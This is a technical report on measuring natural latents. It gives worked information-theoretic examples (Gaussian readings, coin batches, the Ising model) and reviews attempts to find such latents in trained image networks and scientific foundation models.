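Before trusting a test on a network, a researcher can try it on a system whose best latent is already known. People have published only a few such computations, all for distributions that can be written as a formula or a small table. They show how large the errors are when both the distribution and the best latent are known. For continuous latents, these errors are surprisingly large.

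### Twenty-four noisy readings

The most complete example is in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*. A hidden quantity θ has a standard normal distribution, and 24 instruments each measure it with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. The readings are the observables, and θ is the known latent. The post also computes the resampled latent, X′, from the distribution of the readings alone. It gives these errors, in bits:

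| Condition | θ | X′ |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 | 0.001 |
| Strong redundancy | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| Weak redundancy | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The θ column is easy to reproduce by hand. Mediation is exact, because only independent noise is left in the readings once θ is known. For redundancy, we need the variance of θ given some of the readings. Its inverse, the precision, starts at 1, and each reading adds 1/0.5² = 4. The variance is therefore 1/5 after one reading, 1/93 after 23 and 1/97 after all 24. For Gaussian variables, a fall in variance from v to w is worth ½ log₂(v/w) bits, so the stochastic redundancy errors are

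- Strong: ½ log₂(97/5) = 2.139
- Weak: ½ log₂(97/93) = 0.030

The post concludes that the system seems to have at least one approximate natural latent. This is clearly right under weak redundancy, since leaving out one reading loses almost no information about θ. It is doubtful under strong redundancy, because a single reading gives only 1.16 bits about θ, roughly a third of the 3.30 bits that all the readings give together.

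X′ has a slightly lower redundancy error than θ because it contains less information about the readings (3.291 bits instead of 3.300). However, it leaves 0.001 bits of dependence unexplained.

The post also uses X′ to rule out any latent for which 9εm + 7εr is below 2.13 bits, but those constants come from a proof for three observables. If we group the readings into three blocks of eight, the redundancy error of X′ is 0.75 bits, so 9εm + 7εr must be at least 0.75 bits for every latent over the blocks. The simpler check from the previous section gives a stricter limit. Two blocks still share 0.20 bits given the third, so every latent has at least one error of 0.1 bits or more. The theorem's upper bound on the error of X′ is also loose. θ has a redundancy error of 0.78 bits over the three blocks, which gives a bound of 5.4 bits, about seven times the actual error of X′.

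### What grouping the readings changes

Larger blocks give better estimates of θ, so the strong redundancy error of θ falls as the blocks grow. The last column of the table gives the mediation error of a constant latent, which equals the total dependence between the blocks.

| Blocks | Readings per block | Redundancy error of θ (bits) | Mediation error of a constant (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 2.14 | 24.6 |
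| 12 | 2 | 1.71 | 15.7 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.26 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.78 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.49 | 2.3 |

Both columns fall, as expected from chunking, but the error of θ doesn't approach zero. For two halves it is ½ log₂(97/49) = 0.49 bits. Adding more readings raises it slightly. With 2,400 readings in two halves, the error is 0.4997 bits, and the limit is half a bit.

This is because the second half always doubles the amount of data, which nearly halves the variance of θ. Halving the variance adds half a bit of information about θ, however small the variance already was. With a hundred times as many readings, each half determines about one more decimal digit of θ. But the two halves together also determine θ more precisely than before, so each half alone still lacks about half a bit, now about a later digit.

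One might hope that some other mediator would do better than θ. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) found the same half bit for one particular mediator of two Gaussian variables and left open whether it was a true minimum. Its sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), shows that it is. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, any exact mediator has a redundancy error of at least

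½ log₂(1 + ρ)

for one of the variables. The averages of the two halves have a correlation of 48/49, which gives ½ log₂(97/49), exactly the error of θ. So θ is the best exact mediator available.

The proof uses an identity that holds for any distribution and any latent:

sum of the two stochastic redundancy errors = I(Λ;X1,X2) + mediation error − I(X1;X2)

For θ over the two halves, the redundancy errors sum to 3.30 + 0 − 2.31 = 0.99 bits, or 0.49 bits for each half. An exact mediator can lower this sum only by containing less information about the observables. The minimum information it must contain was already known for Gaussian variables.

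According to the formula, the minimum error rises as the two variables become more alike, then drops to zero when they are identical, because either one can serve as the latent. This discontinuity is real and also affects the example that opened this report. If the temperature of a gas can vary continuously, estimating any exact mediator between two chunks of the gas from just one chunk loses at least about half a bit.

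### The best compromise between the errors

Accepting a little mediation error reduces the redundancy errors considerably. Let r be the correlation between the two halves that remains once the latent is known. The mediation error is then −½ log₂(1 − r²), and *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* derives the smallest possible redundancy error:

½ log₂[(1 + ρ)/(1 + r)]

The redundancy error falls fastest when the mediation error first rises from zero. With r = 0.25, the mediation error is 0.05 bits, about 2 per cent of what the halves share, and the redundancy error falls from 0.49 to 0.33 bits. The two errors are equal when r = ρ/(1 + ρ), where each is 0.203 bits. As the number of readings grows, this value rises to 0.208 bits, so no latent over two nearly identical Gaussian variables can have all its errors below about a fifth of a bit. The post also reports a random search over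 latents, which found none that beat the formula.

Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.18 to the average of all 24 readings gives a latent that reaches the compromise. The noise hides the digits that can't be determined from only half the readings. θ contains the same information about the readings as their average with noise of standard deviation 0.10.

### Constants and copies as baselines

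A latent with an error of 0.49 bits would be useless if the halves shared only 0.5 bits, so we need to compare its error with those of the trivial latents that Gillen and Harwood describe, a constant and a copy of one of the halves.

The constant's only error is its mediation error, which is −½ log₂(1 − (48/49)²) = 2.31 bits. The copy's only error is its redundancy error for the other half, which has no limit because the readings are real numbers. Even if we copy only the average of the half, the other half leaves about 6.4 bits of that average undetermined when it is recorded to two decimal places, and 9.7 bits when it is recorded to three.

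Against these baselines, θ does well over the two halves. It accounts for all 2.31 bits that they share, and its redundancy errors are only 0.49 bits each. For blocks as small as single readings, θ does worse than a constant. Two single readings have a correlation of 0.8 and share 0.74 bits, so a constant has a total error of 0.74 bits. The redundancy errors of θ are 0.42 bits each, or 0.85 bits together.

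### Rounding the latent

All the figures for θ so far use the stochastic conditions. The deterministic conditions require us to round it, which makes it a worse mediator. The table compares several latents over the two halves:

| Latent | Form of redundancy | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | either | 2.31 | 0 |
| Whether θ is positive | deterministic | 1.5 | 0.15 |
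| θ sorted into four equally likely intervals | deterministic | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Average of the readings plus noise of 0.18 | stochastic | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| θ | stochastic | 0 | 0.49 |
| Copy of one half | either | 0 | 0 for that half, unlimited for the other |

The sign of θ is uncertain only when θ is close to zero, so either half nearly always determines it. But the two halves are still strongly dependent given the sign. Dividing θ into finer intervals explains more of this dependence, but puts more values of θ close to a boundary, where the interval is uncertain.

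More readings don't remove the conflict if the rounding stays the same. With 2,400 readings instead of 24, the redundancy error of the sign falls to about 0.015 bits, but its mediation error rises to about 4.6 bits, because the halves now share many more digits of θ. To limit the mediation error, the researcher has to narrow the intervals as the data improve, and values near the new boundaries then cause the same problem as before.

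### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate their theorem with a coin example that is easy to mistake for a natural latent. A coin with a uniformly random bias is flipped in two batches of 1,000 flips each. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, the side that came up more often. They compute this figure exactly by summing over all 1,001 × 1,001 possible pairs of head counts.

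They also check it with a rough estimate. A batch of 1,000 flips locates the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is uncertain only if the bias is within about 0.03 of a half. That happens about 6 per cent of the time, and the uncertainty is then up to one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

The theorem limits the uncertainty about the median given the bias to 0.12 bits, or to 0.058 bits in its tighter form. The true uncertainty is about 0.041 bits, quite close to the tighter bound. It is lower than both bounds because someone who knows the bias doesn't have to estimate it from the second batch.

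None of this makes the median a natural latent, because it explains only a small part of what the batches share. The paper's formulas are enough to work out how much that is. The order of the flips contains no information about the bias, so only the number of heads matters. A batch of n flips gives

log₂(n + 1) − (average entropy of the number of heads, given the bias)

bits about the bias. This is 4.38 bits for 1,000 flips and 4.88 bits for 2,000. Since the batches are independent given the bias, they share 4.38 + 4.38 − 4.88 = 3.88 bits.

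The median has 1 bit of entropy, and the second batch provides 0.94 bits of information about it. The median's mediation error is therefore 3.88 − 0.94 = 2.94 bits, which means it leaves out about three quarters of the shared information.

We can improve the latent by sorting the share of heads in the first batch into more intervals of equal width:

| Intervals | Entropy (bits) | Redundancy error, second batch (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
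|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a constant) | 0 | 0 | 3.88 |
| 2 (the median) | 1 | 0.06 | 2.94 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.35 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

This is the trade-off that *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* describes in general terms. With 16 intervals, both errors are well below the constant's error of 3.88 bits. A copy of the number of heads in the first batch has a much larger redundancy error, 6.1 bits. Copying the whole sequence of flips raises it to about 722 bits, nearly all of it due to the order of heads and tails.

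Like θ, the unrounded bias mediates exactly, and its stochastic redundancy error is 0.499 bits. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* reports the same half-bit error for an unknown bias in general and argues that, given enough data, it appears in any well-behaved family of distributions with a continuous parameter.

Longer batches reduce the error only relative to the information the batches share. With a million flips each, the batches share about 8.9 bits, and the bias still has a redundancy error of half a bit. Requiring errors below 0.1 bits would rule out the bias at any batch length, although it is a standard example of a natural latent. For continuous latents, it is more sensible to require that the errors be small compared with the shared information.

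### Small tables and a model of a magnet

Discrete latents don't have this minimum error. *Two Classical Answers* works through an example of a shared bit with noise. X1 is a fair bit, and X2 is a copy of it, except that with some probability an independent fair bit replaces the copy.

| Probability of replacement | Mutual information (bits) | Largest redund (bits) | Redundancy error of a copy of X1 (bits) |
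|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.955 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 10% | 0.714 | 0 | 0.286 |

Even 1 per cent noise reduces the largest exact redund to a constant, but the approximate errors change gradually with the noise. At 1 per cent, a copy of X1 is a natural latent to within 0.045 bits. A constant's mediation error equals the mutual information, so the copy is a much better latent in every row.

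The observables here contain only the shared bit and some noise, so the copy is no longer just a baseline. Whether a copy counts as trivial therefore depends on how much private information the observables contain. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* speculates that the advantage of exact agreement may partly explain why language and the genetic code use discrete symbols.

Gillen and Harwood's search over pairs of binary variables covers the noisier cases. When two fair bits disagree more than a quarter of the time, the best latent the search found is a constant. When they disagree less often, it is a noisy bit that is more likely to match their shared value if they agree and is a fair coin toss if they don't.

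The gap between stochastic and deterministic latents is widest when the bits disagree 11 per cent of the time. At that point a constant and a copy each have a total error of half a bit, the lowest of any deterministic latent. The noisy bit has a total error of about 0.275 bits. Gillen and Harwood showed that no small change to the noisy bit lowers this error. They think no other latent has a lower error, but they have not proved it.

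The Ising model is closer to the physical systems that motivated the theory. It is a grid of atoms that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. At low temperatures most of the atoms point the same way, and this shared direction is the obvious latent for two distant regions. *Conditional On Long-Range Signal, Ising Still Factors Locally* argues that once this direction is known, each atom still depends directly only on its neighbours, so the rest of the model is no harder to handle.

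The argument is that fixing the consensus has nearly the same effect as a weak magnetic field. In a grid of a million atoms, S is the number pointing up minus the number pointing down. At low temperatures S is close to either a million or minus a million, with a spread on the order of a thousand. A weak upward field multiplies the probability of each state by a factor such as exp(S/30,000). This factor varies by only a few per cent among the mostly upward states, so their relative probabilities stay nearly the same. But it makes them about 10²⁹ times as likely as the mostly downward states, whose probability becomes negligible. The field acts on each atom separately, so it adds no new connections between them.

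The post states that it leaves the approximation undefined, and it gives no errors in bits. For a simplified estimate, suppose we sample 25 widely spaced atoms from each of two distant regions, and each atom independently points against the consensus 10 per cent of the time. The majority in one sample is then wrong about once in six million cases, so the redundancy error of the consensus is at most about four millionths of a bit. A constant latent has a mediation error of almost exactly 1 bit. The redundancy error of the consensus falls exponentially as the samples grow, unlike that of θ, because the consensus has only two well-separated states and so no further digits to estimate.

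This case is favourable only because all the probability is in known, well-separated groups. The million-bit channel in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* also has tiny errors, but its latent changes completely when the rare state becomes common.

### The distance from a recorded network

All of these computations start from a known distribution. The code for the 24 readings works from their covariance matrix without drawing samples. The coin script sums over a known table, and the searches over small tables set the probabilities. The results show that the errors can be calculated and that the bounds hold in the cases people have tried. They provide no evidence about neural networks, unknown distributions, or how well any estimator works.

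Suppose a researcher estimated the mediation error of θ from correlations in 1,000 draws of θ and the 24 readings. The true value is zero, but chance correlations among the 276 pairs of readings would add about 0.2 bits to the estimate. Reducing this excess to 0.001 bits, the size of the true mediation error of X′, would take about 200,000 draws. These figures are for an easy case, with Gaussian variables, a single hidden quantity and a formula known to be right.

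Numerical searches on small tables are also weaker evidence than they seem, because finding no counterexample mainly shows that counterexamples are hard to reach from where the optimiser started. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* supported its theorem with a plot of the worst cases an optimiser could find, but the theorem later turned out to be false.

A commenter on the resampling post asked whether checks on a complex model such as Llama would have to be empirical, using samples and statistical tests, or could use the model's mechanism, as is possible when the factorisation is given. A co-author replied that this was a big open question. The 24 readings at least provide an easy calibration test for the empirical approach. A researcher can draw as many samples as there are recorded inputs, run the estimator without the formula, and check that it returns 2.31 bits of mediation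 error for a constant and 0.49 bits of redundancy error for θ over the two halves.

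## What attempts on trained networks have found

Few people have looked for natural latents in trained networks. Most of the known attempts are Wentworth's, some with Lorell, and he has described them only briefly, in yearly updates and online comments. The most encouraging result comes from a small image generator, in which distant parts of an image seemed to depend on the same few variables. His accounts don't include mediation or redundancy errors in bits for any network.

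### Two experiments on handwritten digits

By the end of 2022, Wentworth had experimented with two small networks trained on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. He used one, a classifier, to test a hypothesis related to peak breadth, which is roughly how far a network's weights can move from their trained values before its performance suffers. A handful of images that the network had misclassified or only just classified correctly dominated all the effects, and the phenomenon he was looking for turned out not to matter much.

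The usual training loss makes this kind of result likely. If a classifier gives the correct label probability p, the loss changes with the score for that label at a rate of 1 − p. The rate is 0.001 for an image that the network gets right with 99.9 per cent confidence, and 0.5 for a borderline image. In a measure that depends on the square of this rate, the borderline image counts 250,000 times as much, so it could outweigh the rest of the 60,000 MNIST training images combined if the network were 99.9 per cent confident about each of them. A commenter suggested reweighting the images. Wentworth thought this might work, but he moved on to a generator without spending much time on it. He hadn't measured mediation or redundancy in the classifier, so the experiment provides little evidence about natural latents either way.

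The second network turned a latent vector, z, into an image. Wentworth computed the Jacobian of the image with respect to z, a table of the rates at which each pixel changes as each coordinate of z changes. He then took the Jacobian's singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions in the latent space that move the image in perpendicular directions. Each of these latent directions has a singular value, which is approximately how much the image changes per unit of change in z, for small changes along that direction. A large singular value indicates a local degree of freedom, meaning a way in which the image can easily vary. If the value is close to zero, small changes in z along that direction hardly change the image.

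A made-up generator with three latent coordinates and four pixels shows how this works:

| Pixel | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Left 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Right 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Increasing *a* brightens all four pixels. Increasing *b* or *c* changes the contrast within one half of the image. The singular values are 2, 1.4 and 1.4, so there are three degrees of freedom. No change in *z* can brighten the left half while darkening the right half by the same amount, so that direction is inaccessible.

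Wentworth reported two findings from the real generator. For the first, he took two generators trained on the same data and found a latent vector for each that produced approximately the same image. The two generators roughly agreed on which directions of change in the image were degrees of freedom.

For the second, he computed the decomposition separately for different chunks of the image. He expected non-adjacent chunks to depend strongly on the same few latent directions and otherwise to depend on different ones, and this was basically what he found.

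### How the Jacobian stands in for the two conditions

The second finding resembles a natural latent if we treat z as varying slightly and at random around one image. In the made-up generator, either half reveals the change in a, because the contrast changes cancel out when we average the half's two pixels. If the changes in a, b and c are independent, the changes in the two halves are independent once we know the change in a, because the left half then depends only on b and the right half only on c. The change in a is then an exact natural latent over the changes in the two halves.

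More generally, a direction is redundant if both chunks are sensitive to it, because a researcher can estimate movement along it from either chunk. The shared directions mediate between the chunks if z has a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction and the chunks are otherwise sensitive to different, perpendicular directions.

To convert this into bits, a researcher has to add noise, as with any continuous latent. Suppose z varies with a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, and each pixel has independent noise of 0.1. A chunk with a singular value of 1 for that direction gives 3.3 bits about it, while a chunk with a singular value of 0.01 gives 0.007 bits. Wentworth's account includes no noise level or singular values, so we can't calculate the errors.

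The experiment tested something the generator's design doesn't guarantee. In many generators the full vector z is automatically a mediator, but a small set of its directions may not be. How surprising the finding is depends on how many coordinates z has, which he doesn't give. If z had only five, two chunks would necessarily depend on the same five directions or fewer. He also doesn't mention a comparison with an untrained generator.

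A first-order test can also miss important variables. The two halves of a handwritten 4 both show that it is a 4, which is probably the most obvious thing they share. But a small change in z is unlikely to turn a 4 into a 9, so the Jacobian would mainly reveal shared features of style, such as slant or thickness. The shared directions might also differ between images, in which case they would not be a single latent for the whole dataset.

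The agreement between the two generators is weaker evidence. If both can produce the same images near a given one, they will agree on the local degrees of freedom even if no variable satisfies either condition. Wentworth said the experiment revealed little about network internals in general. The commenter who had suggested reweighting the images thought such methods were too local to reveal much about internals, because networks with very different internals can behave the same way on realistic data. Wentworth described all this work as rough heuristic testing and said he had not carefully derived the predictions from the theory.

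### The image editor

Almost two years after Wentworth announced the project, critics pointed out that it had no major empirical tests. He replied that he had many pieces of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not necessarily in a form that others could check. The next attempt on a trained network was meant to produce more visible evidence.

From late 2023 to early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor. According to *The Plan − 2024 Update*, they wanted to find natural latents inside a standard image generator and let users edit them. If natural latents match human concepts better than other internal variables do, editing them should feel like changing recognisable things in the picture. Users' reactions would then show how well the theory worked in practice.

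They chose the easiest and crudest method at every step. They didn't expect this to succeed, but hoped a failure would be informative. The editor did not work very well, and they learned little from it. They now regard the project as a major mistake.

A failed edit is hard to interpret because it could have several causes. The chosen parts of the image may have no natural latent, the crude method may have found the wrong variable, or it may have found the right variable but changed it in a way the rest of the generator couldn't use. Measuring the mediation and redundancy errors before editing would have helped to distinguish these cases, but the update doesn't report them.

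When a reader asked how this fitted with the earlier success, Wentworth replied that the two sets of experiments had worked about equally well, but that he and Lorell had set a much higher bar for the editor. In the MNIST generator, it was enough to move anything in any natural way, while in the editor they wanted to do things like move one person's head.

The theory suggests why the second task is harder. Lighting affects nearly every patch of a photograph, so it could be a natural latent over patches from anywhere in the picture. The position of one person's head mainly affects the patches that show the head or its surroundings. A researcher looking for it would first need to find the right group of patches, which changes with where the person stands.

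*Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, announces Paint With Ember, a tool that lets users generate and edit images by directly manipulating a model's activations. The tool uses sparse autoencoder features, which Goodfire selects for sparsity rather than for mediation or redundancy. It therefore doesn't test natural latents, but it could be a useful comparison for anyone who tries to build an image editor based on them.

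### The shift in 2025

After the editor, Wentworth and Lorell returned mostly to theory. They also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics, hoping to find the summary variables that engineers now choose by hand when simulating a fluid at several scales. This produced nothing notable. At the end of 2024 they were working on another project with an image generator, but the following year's update includes no result from it.

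In 2022, Wentworth wrote that theory was progressing faster than he expected and practice slightly slower, and that this could be a warning sign that a theory was losing touch with reality. Asked about it two years later, he said that putting the theory into practice had been about as hard as he expected.

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth says that he and Lorell still publish some work on natural latents but now focus mainly on finding the next step beyond them. He divides the remaining work into two approaches. The first, which was the main motivation for natural latents, starts from physical systems and looks for summaries that suit them, such as temperature for gases. The second starts from networks. A researcher would train networks on images or video of physical systems, work out what each one represents and how, and then look for regularities across different designs and datasets.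 Wentworth says the second approach is much less developed.

One difficulty is that a network may fail to learn a natural latent that is present in its data. A commenter on the update points out that training improves a network through many small changes. If a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all of them are in place, training has to find it more or less by chance. If the network can learn it in useful pieces, the time required depends mainly on the largest piece. The commenter's example of a task that networks can't learn in pieces is parity, which involves working out whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd or even number of ones.

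Suppose two long strings of random bits each have a hidden subset of positions, and the strings are related only in that the bits at those positions have the same parity in both. This parity is an exact natural latent of 1 bit, because either string determines it and the strings are independent given it. But if the subsets are large, a network trained in the usual way would almost certainly never learn it. This doesn't contradict the translation theorem, because a network that hasn't learned the parity hasn't learned the distribution of the data. Failing to find a natural latent in a network is therefore weak evidence that the world doesn't contain one.

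Other commenters were more critical of the whole project. One argued that Wentworth and Lorell were going straight from a few examples to a general theory, and recommended first studying many particular concepts in detail. Another thought they had come to understand some extremely simple cases slightly better, and doubted that any single formula could explain what makes a good concept. Published measurements from trained networks would be the natural way to answer these critics.

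### Images or language models

Wentworth prefers image generators for his own project, and in *The Plan − 2024 Update* he argues that interpretability research in general should focus mostly on image networks and that the field's concentration on language models is a mistake. His reason, both for his own work and for the field, is that pixels are easier than words to relate to physical things.

One commenter replied that interpretability is nowhere near answering questions about how a network's internals relate to the physical world. Researchers are still trying to learn when networks divide into modules, how they correct errors in their activations and what training prevents them from learning. The commenter argued that the answers are probably much the same for images and text, so it matters little which one a researcher studies. Wentworth responded that the gap between these questions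 and the ones that matter is the problem. He thinks it looks so hard to close largely because the field studies language models.

Others defended text because it is already close to the concepts people use. Wentworth considers this a disadvantage because he thinks the step from raw data to concepts is one of the main things researchers need to understand. Another participant added that many of the simplest concepts are nouns, which tokenization already picks out, leaving little for an interpretability researcher to discover.

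Commenters also disagreed about how model size affects interpretability. One had heard that more techniques work on large, capable language models than on small networks, possibly because larger models have more structured representations. Another weakly expected larger models to be harder to interpret. A third thought that interpretability works best in a middle range, because models less capable than GPT-2 are too primitive for human intuitions to apply, while very large ones are expensive to study and can hold a vast number of features. Someone suggested trying natural latents on greatly oversized image models, though the cost might be prohibitive.

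Wentworth worried that findings about today's networks might not remain relevant. For example, a model that reasons at length before answering uses its tokens differently from one that simply continues a text, so a correct finding about the second might be of little use for the first.

Images seem a better place than language models to start measuring natural latents. Patches of an image are separate observables, and some image generators satisfy mediation by design, while the token positions of a language model have exact natural latents that are trivial. But success with images wouldn't show that the method works for language models, and researchers who want to understand them will eventually have to solve the problem of trivial latents.

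### Does agreement between networks only reflect shared data?

Many researchers have compared the internal representations of different networks and found them similar. Wentworth and Lorell cite such similarity as evidence that different systems converge on the same concepts. But the representations may be similar because people made all the networks' training data.

The discussion around *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* includes an early version of this point. A network that learns to predict English captions for pictures has to understand the pictures in terms of English concepts. Finding those concepts in the network would then be evidence about the captions, but not necessarily about how the world divides into natural parts.

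The essay *An Ontology of Representations*, from February 2026, develops the objection further. It accepts the mathematics of natural latents and that networks converge, but argues that shared data and similar learning methods are enough to explain the convergence. Image networks learn from photographs of things that people found worth photographing, and language models learn from what people wrote about many of the same things. Networks trained on very different data, such as simulations of quantum mechanics, might end up with representations that have no counterpart in ours.

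The essay argues that more data might not lead networks to a single set of concepts, although a defender could say that they will converge once their data are varied enough. Its reasons are that even a combination of satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would reflect the instruments people have built and the things they chose to measure, and that physics uses different theories at different scales, which don't always fit together smoothly.

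One commenter disagreed in part, concluding that the structure of the world constrains what networks learn more than the essay allows. The evidence came from experiments with a model that learns which items tend to occur close together in time. The model's performance fell by 95 per cent when the commenter shuffled the order of the data, which suggests that it had learned about real sequences. On gene expression data, the same approach raised a score from 0.534 to 0.902, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other results supported the essay. When the model could memorise its training text, nothing it learned transferred to new text, so convergence is not automatic. The comment gives too little detail to judge these experiments, which did not directly compare the concepts of two networks.

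Better evidence comes from models of chemistry and biology, whose data contain far less human description than photographs and captions do. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some took text descriptions of a molecule's structure as input, and others took the positions of its atoms. Edamadaka and colleagues gave the models the same structures, recorded the activations in the last hidden layer, and checked whether structures that were close together in one model's activations were also close together in another's.

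The models agreed substantially, even across types of input. The similarity between text-based models and models that use atomic positions exceeded the highest values previously found between language and image models. Among models of materials, those that predicted energies more accurately were more similar to the best model. Human captions and people's taste in photographs cannot easily explain these similarities.

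Other results from the same study support the objection. Training data affected the representations more than the design of the network did. For example, a model trained on small molecules differed from nearly all the models trained on materials, including one with a very similar design. When Edamadaka and colleagues gave unfamiliar molecules to the models trained on materials, nearly all of these models produced similar representations that contained little information. Measured by the overall arrangement of the structures, the models were more alike than on familiar materials, but they agreed less about which structures were close neighbours.

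Networks can get high similarity scores because they have all discarded the same information. Similarly, a constant latent satisfies redundancy because it carries no information. Similarity scores don't test whether the shared information accounts for the dependence between parts of a molecule, so even the models' agreement on familiar structures doesn't show that they have found natural latents.

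The theorem assumes that both models have the same distribution over the observables, so shared data are a requirement of the theorem rather than a rival explanation. The shared-data objection is stronger against the wider hypothesis that very different minds will learn the same concepts, because those minds may learn from different data. A natural latent could still carry over to a new dataset if it is natural under both distributions. Researchers could check this by measuring the errors on both datasets, which would be more informative than another similarity score.

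### The search for a direct test

Eight searches of preprints and the wider web, covering both language models and image networks, found no study from 2025 or 2026 that estimates both mediation and redundancy on the activations of a trained network. The searches may have missed unpublished work or work that uses different terms for the two conditions.

Researchers have more often measured redundancy alone, as in the diffused redundancy study of image networks. An earlier example uses information instead of accuracy. *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (2022) examines agents trained on simulated tasks, including one in traffic. It takes a property S that the researchers chose in advance, such as whether another car is near the intersection, and divides an agent's hidden representation Z into a first half, Z1, and a second half, Z2. The measure of redundancy is

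R = I(S;Z1) + I(S;Z2) − I(S;Z)

The researchers estimated the three terms with MINE, the neural estimator described earlier, and found positive redundancy in every case.

The measure is closely related to the redundancy condition. If the whole representation determines S, then

R = H(S) − H(S|Z1) − H(S|Z2)

The last two terms are the deterministic redundancy errors, so S is a good redund when R is close to H(S). A positive R alone is much weaker evidence, because R is still 0.1 bits when S has 1 bit of entropy and each half leaves 0.45 bits of uncertainty about it. The estimate can also be too high if MINE misses more information in the whole representation than in the two halves together.

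The study doesn't test mediation. A single property of this kind would probably fail that test, as an image's label would. A researcher could estimate the mediation error, I(Z1;Z2|S), from the same recordings.
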